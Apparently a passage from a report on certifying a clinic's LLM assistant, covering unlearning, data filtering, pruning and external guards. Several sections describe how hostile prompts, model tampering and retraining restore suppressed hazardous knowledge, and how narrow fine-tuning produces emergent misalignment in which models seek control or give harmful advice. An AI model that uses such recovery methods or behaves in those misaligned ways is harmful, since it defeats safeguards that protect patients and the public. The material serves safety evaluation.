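| What happened | Accuracy on material to forget: original → after unlearning → after retraining | Accuracy on material to keep, at the same stages |
|---|---|---|
| Everything seemed lost but came back | 78.9% → 9.1% → 80.0% | 65.5% → 6.2% → 65.0% |
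| Everything was lost for good | 78.9% → 0.0% → 2.1% | 65.5% → 0.0% → 1.8% |
| Most of the target stayed lost | 78.9% → 27.8% → 31.5% | 65.5% → 51.4% → 53.5% |

The result in the last row comes closest to what a supplier would want, but its test was easier to pass because the retraining used unrelated data. In the other rows, the retraining used the material the model was supposed to forget. The model in the last row also lost 14 percentage points on material it was supposed to keep.

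*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of circuit breakers, which did so well in the IBM study. Circuit breakers suppressed hazardous biology knowledge in an 8-billion-parameter model, lowering its score on a multiple-choice test from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best hostile prompt raised the score to only 28%, but altering the model itself raised it to 66%. A tester who could only type questions would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Only one of the eight methods in the study kept the score below 57% under every attack. It held the score to 36%, but the resulting model could barely write fluently.

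Newer unlearning methods resist retraining better. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied Deeb and Roger's test to knowledge of cyberattacks in Llama-3.1-8B. A standard method cut accuracy from 57.6% to 28.7%, and retraining brought it back to 54.6%. The best new combination cut accuracy to 25.9%, and retraining raised it to only 31.6%, while general knowledge barely changed. If guessing gives 25%, the model after retraining had 91% of its original above-chance accuracy with the standard method and 20% with the new one. The researchers explain that ordinary unlearning mostly alters a few broad patterns of activation that many facts share, so retraining on some facts restores the others. Their method alters smaller patterns that retraining doesn't easily reverse.

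Tests that look inside a model can also overstate or understate what it retains. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Suppression or Deletion* that most of 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers only suppressed what they targeted. Even a classifier retrained without any pictures of birds recognised over 95% of them once the researchers restored certain internal features. But they restored these features by copying amplified values from the original model, which may have supplied some of the missing information. Conversely, Deeb and Roger point out that probes have failed to find knowledge that models later revealed under hostile prompts.

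Certifiers face a further difficulty with insulin because dosing advice isn't a single fact. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) shows that a model can often deduce a fact it can no longer recall from related knowledge it retains. A model that can no longer recall the usual advice to halve a dose might still deduce it from information it retains about fasting and blood sugar.

None of these language-model studies tested a model with more than 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so they cannot show how completely a capability can be removed from a frontier model.

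### When suppression might be enough

A patient can type questions but cannot retrain the assistant. If the supplier keeps the weights to itself, suppressed dosing knowledge may be nearly as safe in ordinary use as missing knowledge. Suppression may even be preferable, since the assistant needs some of that knowledge to recognise questions it should refer to the nurse. The supplier would then have to show how rarely the assistant reveals the knowledge, and could not base the unused-function claim on the capability being absent. Che and colleagues warn that tests with typed inputs can only set a lower limit on how badly a model can behave.

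The supplier is also likely to retrain the model, perhaps to improve its explanations or add a language. Jain and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on an apparently unrelated task can remove a safety wrapper by accident. Xiao and colleagues cite later work in which harmless fine-tuning undid unlearning. A supplier could therefore bring back the dosing advice by fine-tuning the model only to make its tone friendlier.

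### Side effects outside the training subject

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals that have nothing to do with the product. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a frontier model that complied with more harmful requests after training on ordinary instructions with no harmful examples, and notes that others have seen the same in several families of open models. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data raised the share of successful attacks on models that serve as guards from 9.2% to 17.1%.

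Training on medical material doesn't reliably help either. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medically fine-tuned models with their originals and found no significant overall safety benefit. The UltraMedical models became safer, but Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. The paper suggests that practice in answering clinical questions teaches a model to comply, which may make it refuse less often, and the clinic's assistant would get much the same practice from thousands of questions about soup and laxatives.

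A stranger effect is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 in models trained to write insecure code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. The effect therefore depended on the apparent purpose of the examples as well as their content.

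The 2026 paper traces the effect to a pattern of activations that exists in the model before fine-tuning. When the researchers blocked this pattern during training, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added the pattern to a model that had not been fine-tuned, misalignment rose as high as 45.4%. This suggests narrow training can strengthen a tendency the base model already has.

Studies disagree about how easily this happens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and training methods. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced the effect but found it highly sensitive to minor features of the data. In that study, a few good examples seemed to reverse the effect almost at once, but the apparent reversal depended largely on the length of the replies.

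*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that models trained on incorrect advice tend to make harmful recommendations, while those trained on insecure code tend to seek control or violate privacy. The clinic has no reason to train its assistant on insecure code, but it might use old chats in which staff gave poor advice. Checking its training examples for errors would therefore help prevent harmful recommendations on other topics as well as wrong answers about bowel preparation.

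### Evidence gathered before fine-tuning

The experiments suggest that a supplier who wants to use the good safety results published by the base model's developer should treat evidence about abilities differently from evidence about refusals. If the developer found that the model can write an insulin schedule, the supplier should assume that it still can after fine-tuning, even if it no longer does. But fine-tuning may have changed any refusals the developer found.

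The supplier can still use the earlier results to decide what to test. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used a model's activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Such predictions could help the supplier choose test questions, but they are a weak substitute for running the tests.

It also has to run more than one kind of test. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that the apparent effect of fine-tuning on safety could change with the choice of questions or grader. Some of the models tested wrote incoherent replies, which automatic graders couldn't judge reliably.

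*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* adds that a single safety score after fine-tuning combines faults the model already had with faults that fine-tuning introduced. The supplier can separate them by asking the model the same questions before and after fine-tuning.

Repeating the fine-tuning can change the result too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which Canada's National Research Council prepared for the country's AI safety institute, calls for several rounds of training and testing before estimating how safe a fine-tuned model is. A certificate should therefore name the exact weights that the supplier tested. If the supplier loses those weights and repeats the training on the same chats, it needs to test the new model.

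## Experiments on building models that lack the unwanted capabilities

The unused-function claim would be easier to support if the model had no dosing knowledge that fine-tuning could hide or restore. The supplier could train a model that never acquires this knowledge, or permanently remove it from a general model.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried both approaches on a small scale. They suggest that narrow models may have fewer dangerous capabilities than general ones and be easier to understand and verify. But they note that the most competent systems in any field are general models, and their experiments point to two reasons why good narrow models are hard to build.

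### Narrow skills that depend on broader training

The first experiment used an artificial task based on parity, which means whether the number of 1s in a set of bits is odd or even. Each input contained 64 bits, plus a few more that indicated which problem to solve. In each of four simple problems, the network had to give the parity of four particular bits, and it had to learn from examples which four. In the composite problem, the network had to give the parity of all 16 of these bits.

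Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the simple and composite problems. Of these, 27 learned the composite problem, typically within 200 million examples. They then trained 40 networks on the composite problem alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples.

The number of possibilities helps explain the difference. There are 635,376 ways to choose four bits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that can already solve the four simple problems only has to combine their answers.

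The researchers call the task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad range of text. But a model that reads patients' messages needs a good grasp of ordinary English to understand one like "nothing's happened yet and I drank it all an hour ago", and it would be unlikely to learn that from leaflets about bowel preparation.

### Cutting a general model down

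The supplier could instead start with a general model and prune it, which means deleting parts such as neurons. This would be easy if dosing knowledge had its own neurons. To see how separate skills are inside a network, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two families of parity problems. They then deleted the neurons that mattered least to one family's composite problem, trying to keep the ability to solve that problem and remove the ability to solve the other family's.

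As the researchers deleted neurons, performance on the wanted problem often fell quickly, and some neurons mattered to both families of problems. Even when the researchers deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little further training could often recover part of the unwanted one. The skills overlapped more in some networks than in others.

They had more success after some extra training on the wanted problem with a penalty on the size of each neuron's weights:

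total loss = error on the wanted problem + λ × (sum of the sizes of all neurons' weights)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, which pushes whole neurons towards zero unless the wanted problem needs them. The researchers could then delete more neurons and could no longer recover the unwanted skill.

Michaud and colleagues also compared pruning with training a small model from scratch and with distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs. For recognising handwritten even digits, pruning a network trained on all ten digits reached 97% accuracy with fewer examples than the other methods. For predicting Python code, pruning the language model Llama-3.2-1B and retraining it on Python gave better results for a given model size and amount of data. They present this as a tentative finding, and it assumes somebody has already paid to train the general model.

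For Python, random deletion worked about as well after retraining as deleting the parts that seemed least important. This suggests that Llama has no separate set of Python neurons. The researchers didn't test what else the pruned digit and Python models could do. Their comparison therefore supports pruning as an efficient way to make a small model, but it doesn't show that the small model has lost any capability a certifier is worried about.

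### Leaving the material out

Developers can also filter the training data to remove documents about the unwanted subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, the largest published experiment of this kind, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted the models to lack knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase and restored the harmless ones.

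When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer to a weapons-related question separately, they did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Circuit breakers, the method that scrambles a model's activations on unwanted requests, did about as well at first. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the circuit breakers soon stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. This difference matters to a supplier that wants to fine-tune its assistant to change its tone without bringing back dosing advice.

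In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, which is closer to the clinic's problem. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents from the training data, so they could cut one medical phrase from an otherwise harmless page. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It lost a little ability in biology and had no noticeable loss in other subjects.

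Rathi and Radford's filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one 30th. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging, although the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was still very small. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses.

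Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to reduce the harm done by such mistakes. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology and allowed articles labelled as biology to change only that part. After training, they set that part to zero. In effect, they designed the network to be pruned. In a companion test with two languages, even unlabelled text in the unwanted language mostly changed the reserved part. The biology model had 254 million parameters and was trained on English Wikipedia. It had less knowledge of biology than a filtered model, but more of medicine and chemistry than a model whose filter also removed those subjects. The method needed 5 to 6% more computing power.

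### How much training brings the knowledge back

Shilov and colleagues then retrained their models on biology. The model with the deleted part needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an ordinary model, and the filtered models needed 85 to 92 million. A model treated with a standard unlearning method needed only 13 million.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then used some of it to make the model worse at medicine at regular intervals during training. These were their results for models with about 1 billion parameters:

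| Method | Added error on medical questions | Added error on biology questions | Medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million tokens |

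The error figures compare each model with an unfiltered one, and a higher number means the model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer. With suppression, the knowledge took about 20 times as long to return as with filtering alone, and performance on biology was only slightly worse. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the tokens used in the model's original training.

In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, the filtered models resisted up to 305 million tokens of fine-tuning on relevant papers. The token counts are hard to compare, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues tested how well it answers questions. A model may well learn the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it can answer a question about them.

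None of this would stop a determined person who has the weights. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing. They assume the person already has suitable text, but O'Brien and colleagues expect collecting it to be the expensive part. In their own experiment, Maiwald and colleagues withheld virus proteins from models that predict protein sequences and could restore the lost performance for about $80 at most.

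This is less of a risk for the clinic, since its patients cannot retrain the assistant. The figures matter there mainly because they show that filtering leaves less of the unwanted capability in the model than unlearning does. O'Brien and colleagues note earlier arguments that a model's resistance to many kinds of tampering is strong evidence that it lacks a capability. A certifier could use a tampering test to support the unused-function claim, though a better attempt to recover the capability might succeed even if the tested one failed.

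Distillation may achieve the same result with fewer resources. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a new model, with random initial weights, to imitate the outputs of a model that had undergone unlearning. The new model picked up the wanted behaviour but not the suppressed capability. When they instead trained an existing model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material, a few steps of fine-tuning brought the capability back. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this work used models of up to 500 million parameters and at most 500 steps of hostile fine-tuning.

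### Why hacking was harder to remove

A much larger experiment came in October 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material included and 33.3% for the previous model, K3.

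The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept 48 of the 57 percentage points that the uncut version gained over K3, so if hacking is the unwanted capability, the model clearly still has it.

Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the skill to security-related text in a middle stage of training and to security tasks in later training, where the model practised and was rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both but kept the general programming tasks. Those tasks teach a model to read unfamiliar code, find mistakes and test a fix, and an attacker needs much the same abilities. The test also supplied the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, so the model had little need to remember facts.

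O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well on precise facts because only a small share of documents contain them. They contrast such facts with tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise knowledge. Hacking falls between the two, since it needs some special knowledge and a great deal of general ability. Rathi and Radford note that their own filter removes text *about* medicine and may miss text that improves medical ability in less obvious ways.

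The Kimi result is only suggestive, however, because Moonshot built the model on K3's existing base, and any hacking material in K3's first round of training could still have had an effect. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their training data from the beginning.

Dosing advice similarly combines specific facts with general knowledge. Filtering might remove the usual dose reduction for a particular insulin, but it could hardly remove the general knowledge about food and blood sugar from which a model could work out that reduction.

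### The price of a small model

Filtering the original data requires access to the developer's training process and a lot of computing power, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. A supplier that rents a closed model has no such access, so it would have to find a developer that sells a filtered version or train its own.

The computing cost of a model like those in *Deep Ignorance* is fairly easy to estimate. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each token:

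6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

Maiwald and colleagues assume that an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs $4 an hour and runs at about a third of its top speed. At those rates, one training run would take about 19,000 chip-hours and cost about $75,000, or less than $2,000 for each of the supplier's 40 clinics. Staff, failed runs and data would add to the cost, but the filtering used less than 1% of the computing.

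The supplier would get a poor model for its money. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to hold a conversation, and they say the models cannot compete with other open models of similar size. Adapting an existing general model would cost far less and give better explanations, but the adapted model would still contain unwanted capabilities.

Small models compare much better with larger ones when they only have to sort text. To find medical passages, Rathi and Radford trained a classifier with 122 million parameters on educational web pages. It scored 0.880 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a general model with 395 million parameters scored 0.812. Training the small classifier on a mixture that was half medical papers didn't improve its score (0.877). Its advantage seems to have come mostly from a design that suited the task. A larger version of the specialised classifier scored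 0.894.

### An assistant that knows no medicine

Suppose the supplier trains a model without any medical text and puts the clinic's leaflet in its instructions. The model might still be able to explain the leaflet, despite having learned nothing about bowel preparation in training. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models passages containing the answers to questions on the subject removed from their training data, and the models used the passages well.

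Unfortunately, it could do the same with a leaflet from another hospital that tells patients to halve their insulin. In the same experiment, circuit breakers made it harder for models to use forbidden information from a passage. The clinic would have to train the circuit breakers to block advice about insulin without blocking advice about the laxative, though the leaflets would often be very similar.

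The assistant also has to recognise which questions should go to the nurse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the models trained without medical words learned this better than an unfiltered model. The researchers think the filtered models were mainly separating familiar text from unfamiliar text. The filtered models' activations were worse than an unfiltered model's at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, two subjects that the filter had removed. The clinic needs the assistant to distinguish between medical topics in this way, since laxatives and insulin are both medicines.

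A larger problem is that a model without medical knowledge still generates text about medicine. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models produced the sentence "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Removing knowledge is a useful safeguard against someone who wants to make a weapon, because wrong instructions probably won't work, but a patient may follow wrong instructions about insulin. Removing medical knowledge could therefore make dosing advice less accurate but no less likely, in which case the unused-function claim would still fail.

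The capability worth removing from the clinic's assistant is writing free text about doses. The supplier could train a small classifier to read each message and either choose one of perhaps 60 answers written by the clinic's staff or pass the message to the nurse. Patients could still ask questions in their own words, but the assistant could never compose an insulin schedule. It also couldn't give follow-up explanations or any answer the staff hadn't thought to write. The classifier could still choose an unsuitable answer. A patient who asks whether apple juice is all right with their morning insulin might receive only the paragraph on clear drinks, and take it as permission to inject the usual dose.

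## Guards outside the model and the guarantees they give

The supplier of the clinic's assistant could leave the base model unchanged and base its safety case on evidence about the guards between the model and the patient. An insulin schedule written by the model can't harm a patient if a guard blocks it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue for this approach in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They contrast their "dependability" perspective, which places as little trust as possible in the AI, with a "trustworthiness" perspective, which tries to build confidence in the AI itself. They accept that most real systems will need some of each.

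### Moving the evidence to a simpler part

Traditional certification of a critical component requires a near-complete understanding of how it works, which nobody has for a large neural network. It helps that engineers already tend to keep the critical part of a system small and separate from the rest.

Understanding a component also makes testing it more informative. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, Bloomfield and Rushby put the odds of another n failure-free hours at about even. If the engineers were already 95% confident, for other reasons, that it contained no dangerous faults, the same run makes another 10n failure-free hours likely. By that reasoning, a year of 200,000 chats without a failure would be good evidence about the next 2 million. This standard is looser than the 95% bound that required 6 million test chats, so the figures aren't directly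 comparable. The prior confidence has to come from specifications, analysis and proof, which are feasible for a guard of a few hundred lines but not for its base model.

Bloomfield and Rushby's clearest example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. An AI system flies the aircraft, a conventional navigation system checks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft reaches the edge of the block. The certifier doesn't have to know how the AI flies. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a system assuredly guarded, or unassuredly guarded if the guard itself depends on machine learning.

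Traditional assurance has a counterpart to the unused-function claim. Developers must show that any part of the software that doesn't come from the requirements has no unacceptable effect, a property called innocuity. For example, a developer might install a whole mathematics library but need only its trigonometric functions. The clinic's base model resembles a library with a few useful functions and many more that nobody can list. Because the developer can't check those one at a time, a guard would have to make them all harmless at once.

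### Fixed outputs

For a language model, the closest equivalent to an airspace geofence is a fixed output channel. Suppose the base model replaces the small classifier that chooses among 60 staff-written answers and a transfer to the nurse, and can return only a number from 1 to 61. A short program displays the text matching that number, or the nurse's phone number if it receives anything else. The program works without any medical knowledge, and no prompt can make it display an insulin schedule, because none of the 61 texts contains one.

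A choice among 61 texts carries about 6 bits of information (log₂ 61), while a free reply of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 3,300. A model limited to 6 bits can't write a convincing letter from a bank, but it can still choose the wrong answer, so the supplier still has to support the in-domain claim. To check the unused-function claim, a certifier can read all 61 texts and consider what would happen if a patient received each one at the wrong moment. Many approved medical products have outputs that are just as limited.

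A form works equally well as long as no field accepts free text. The assistant might move appointments by filling in a booking number, a date and a time, and a guard could check that the booking belongs to the patient and that the slot is free. But a single free-text field makes most of the base model's unused functions available again. In a box for notes to staff, for example, the model could write that the patient has stopped taking insulin on the clinic's advice, and a nurse might believe it.

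Developers often use constrained decoding to produce output in a fixed format, by letting the model choose only tokens that fit the format. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) points out that this guarantees the form of an output but not its correctness. For example, a correctly formatted date can still be wrong.

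The guard's own code can also contain mistakes. Engineers can rule out many of them with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Such a proof can show, for example, that no input up to a set size will make a program crash with a memory error. But these proofs have taken a great deal of work. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years.

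A guard that only looks up a number and displays a text is far smaller than an operating system kernel, so a supplier could probably afford to verify it. AI models that write proofs may lower the cost. The proof would cover only what the specification requires, so a verified guard would still display a sentence about halving insulin if a member of staff put it into one of the 60 answers.

### What a guard for free text has to know

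Fixed texts rule out follow-up explanations, so the clinic would prefer free text. A conventional guard could block every reply that names a medicine other than the laxative. The supplier could easily prove that such a guard works as specified, but it would allow unwanted advice such as "Halve your usual dose", which names no medicine, and block "Please ask the nurse about your insulin", which the clinic wants the assistant to write. To tell the two apart, a guard has to identify what "dose" refers to and take account of what the patient asked.

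Self-driving cars have the same difficulty. A simple guard can check whether each planned manoeuvre is safe, but only against the car's world model, which is its record of where the road, the vehicles and the people are. AI usually builds that record from camera and sensor data. If a pedestrian is missing from it, the guard will approve a path straight through them. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Its software detected her throughout the last 5.6 seconds before impact, but classified her as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and unknown, and never determined where she was going.

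One solution is to give the guard a cruder model of the world that engineers can verify. Automatic emergency braking, for example, needs little more than a radar and some equations of motion. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that engineers can provide strong assurance for it within a very small ODD, or micro-ODD, such as forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph. Such a guard may brake hard for a cardboard box and cause a rear-end collision, and it does nothing about collisions from the side. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest using several guards, each for its own micro-ODD, and a selector that switches between them.

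The clinic has the opposite problem. Its emergency response is simple, since the system can withhold the reply and show the nurse's number, but it has nothing like radar to detect dosing advice. It could still use micro-ODDs by having patients pick a topic before they type. Under "getting here", a guard could reject any reply that contains a medicine, a unit of dose or a word like "skip", because directions to the car park don't need them. That guard wouldn't work under "your laxative", where replies need all of these. Micro-ODDs would therefore make the easy topics safer but leave the main hazard roughly unchanged.

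The supplier would probably use a second language model to read each reply. Such a filter was the only remedy that made a large difference in Choi and colleagues' trial of healthcare chatbots. Bloomfield and Rushby would consider it an unassured guard. They also argue that language models have no explicit model of the world, which makes them "completely unpredictable". That claim was too strong even for models from 2025, since Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99% of disguised out-of-scope requests in the exam-question trial. But it is hard to answer the narrower objection that nobody can inspect the second model and show that it will always recognise "my usual 20 units" as a question about insulin. The supplier has only test results for the second model, so its assurance again depends on counting trials.

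### Guards that fail together

Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply the failure rates of two unassured systems, for example to conclude that a pair will fail once in 100 million times because each system fails once in 10,000. They argue that some situations are hard for any system to interpret, and that showing the two systems fail independently would take an infeasible amount of testing.

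Suppose the assistant gives dosing advice in one of every 1,000 chats with patients on insulin, and the second model misses one in 1,000 examples of such advice written by the clinic's staff. Multiplying these rates gives one harmful reply in a million chats, but only if the second model catches the assistant's real mistakes as reliably as it catches the staff's examples. It may not, because the assistant often makes those mistakes when a patient's message is unusual. If the second model misses one in ten of them, one chat in 10,000 produces a harmful reply, which is a hundred times as many. The supplier should therefore test the second model on the assistant's real mistakes, though these take longer to collect when the assistant makes fewer of them.

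Extra layers can still be useful if the safety claim doesn't rest on them. Nuclear power stations commonly have three systems:

- The control system runs the plant.
- The limitation system steps in when the plant drifts towards the edge of its safe range.
- The shutdown system stops the reactor, and engineers assure it to the highest standard.

The limitation system is meant to make shutdowns rare, because they are disruptive and expensive. It doesn't have to guarantee safety. Bloomfield and Rushby want the same arrangement for AI. They compare eight designs, and the four with strong assurance all include a conventionally engineered backup guard.

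For the clinic, the backup could be the list of 61 texts. The assistant would write freely, a second model would check each reply, and the system would switch to the fixed texts whenever the second model flagged a reply as doubtful. This is a sensible design, but a nuclear reactor's shutdown system takes its own measurements and acts even if the other two systems detect nothing wrong. The fixed texts would appear only when a language model had flagged a problem, so they offer no protection against bad advice that both models miss.

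### Contracts between layers

Layers can also each check something different. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose this for systems in which a language model plans actions, in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent*. Each layer's contract guarantees some property with a stated probability if the layer's assumption holds, and that property is the next layer's assumption.

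In the paper's example, a caregiver sends a care-home robot to three rooms to check on residents and bring water. The user layer compares the robot's plan with the caregiver's instructions and the home's policies, and would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. The operational layer checks whether the robot is inside its ODD. It blocks the visit to room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and lets the robot use a dim corridor at limited speed. The functional layer controls movement and stops the robot if a resident steps in front of it.

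If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

P(all three hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

With the illustrative values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.77. It is valid even if the layers tend to fail together. The formula that the paper also proposes as a tighter lower bound is actually an upper bound. In the same example it gives 0.830, while the exact formula gives 0.826.

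All three guarantees in this scheme have to hold, so in the worst case the layers' failure rates add up. If the layers split the supplier's target of one harmful answer in 2 million chats equally, each could fail only once in 6 million chats, and by the rule of three, showing that would take 18 million clean trials for each layer. The contracts save work only where the supplier can verify a layer without trials. It could do that for the clinic's ODD, because ordinary code can check the date of the booking and whether a nurse is on duty. The layer that judges the text could then fail once in 2 million chats, so it would need 6 million clean trials, as before.

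Bensalem and colleagues argue that a design needs at least three layers to work, because the checks must happen at different times. A system can check a plan against policy before it acts, but it can check its surroundings only after sensing them, and its movement only while it is moving. This argument is persuasive for a robot, but the third layer is of little use in an assistant that only writes text.

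### Fallback controllers

Ramnauth and colleagues start from another practice in robotics. A capable but unverified controller runs the robot only while a monitor confirms that the robot is in a region where its safety can be enforced. Outside that region, a simpler controller that engineers understand well takes over. The allowed actions in a state s are

A(s) = {a : f(s, a, ξ) is in S for every ξ},

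where S is the set of safe states, ξ stands for everything uncertain, and f gives the next state. In a conversation, s is the chat so far, a is a possible reply and ξ includes whatever the patient does next. The definition is strict, because a reply is allowed only if nothing the patient might do in response leads to an unsafe state.

For a robot arm, f comes from physics. Nobody has an equivalent for patients, so Ramnauth and colleagues use approximate scores, which an "observer" assigns to each reply before the user receives it. One rule might require an empathy score of at least 0.50 when the user seems frustrated, with a tolerance of 0.05, so a reply scoring 0.47 would pass and one scoring 0.21 would fail. If a reply fails, the model tries again, and after a set number of attempts the system can use a prepared fallback. They have used versions of this method in a small-talk agent, a home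 robot that trains autistic adults in conversation, and a system for calming pupils in schools. They state that the method gives no absolute formal guarantee.

Lei and colleagues found that a model that accepts one out-of-scope request becomes more likely to accept others. The clinic could therefore use an observer that follows the whole conversation and switches the assistant to fixed texts for the rest of the chat once anyone mentions a medicine other than the laxative. This would lower the risk, but only testing could measure by how much.

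*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar design from operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. The model proposes actions and a separate set of rules decides what happens, because a prompt is not an enforceable constraint. The paper distinguishes structural constraints, such as capacity limits, from semantic ones, which concern the content of the model's output. A conventional guard can prevent double-booked appointments, but the ban on dosing advice is semantic, and none of these designs turns it into a rule that ordinary code can check. The paper also recommends that every safety requirement have a measurable signal, an action agreed in advance and a person responsible. For the clinic, those might be a doubtful score from the second model, a switch to the fixed texts, and the nurse on duty, who would call the patient back.

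### A limit that holds for every prompt

One method gives a mathematical guarantee for free text. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) add a small "guide" model, G, to a capable general model, L. They train the guide from scratch only on text from the permitted domain, so it gives very low probabilities to text about anything else. The guide never sees the user's prompt.

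When the user sends a prompt x, L drafts a reply y that is N tokens long. The system lets the draft through only if

L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y),

where L(y|x) is the probability that L gives the reply after reading the prompt, G(y) is the probability that the guide gives it, and k is a strictness setting chosen by the developer. A smaller k makes the check stricter. If the draft fails, L tries again, up to T times in all, and then the system declines to answer.

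The guarantee follows in two steps. On any single try, the user receives y only if L drafts it, which happens with probability L(y|x), and the check accepts it. The check accepts y only when L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so the chance of receiving y on that try can't exceed this amount either. With up to T tries,

P(user receives y) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the limit holds for every possible prompt, including attacks nobody has invented yet. No amount of testing could show that the limit holds this broadly.

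For a reply of 20 tokens, with k = 3 and T = 1, 2^(kN) = 2⁶⁰. If the guide gives each token an average probability of 2⁻⁸, as it might for a letter from a bank, then G(y) = 2⁻¹⁶⁰ and the limit is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 in 10³¹. If the reply sounds like the clinic's leaflet and the average is 2⁻², then G(y) = 2⁻⁴⁰ and the limit is 2²⁰, or about a million, which restricts nothing because no probability can be greater than 1. With these settings, the limit restricts a reply only when the guide's average probability per token is below 2⁻³.

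### Adding up the forbidden replies

The limit of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ applies to one exact string of tokens. Dosing advice endangers a patient whatever its wording, so the clinic needs a limit on the total probability of all forbidden replies. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ such replies, their limits would add up to 1 and guarantee nothing. Twenty tokens with 32 choices for each would produce that many strings. Real sentences leave less choice in most places, but nobody can count the dangerous replies.

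Adding up the limits for all forbidden replies of 20 tokens gives 2⁶⁰ × G(F), where G(F) is the probability that the guide would write any of them by itself. For this total to be at most one in 2 million, or about 2⁻²¹, G(F) would have to be no more than 2⁻⁸¹. The supplier couldn't confirm that by sampling from the guide, because doing so would take more than 10²⁴ samples.

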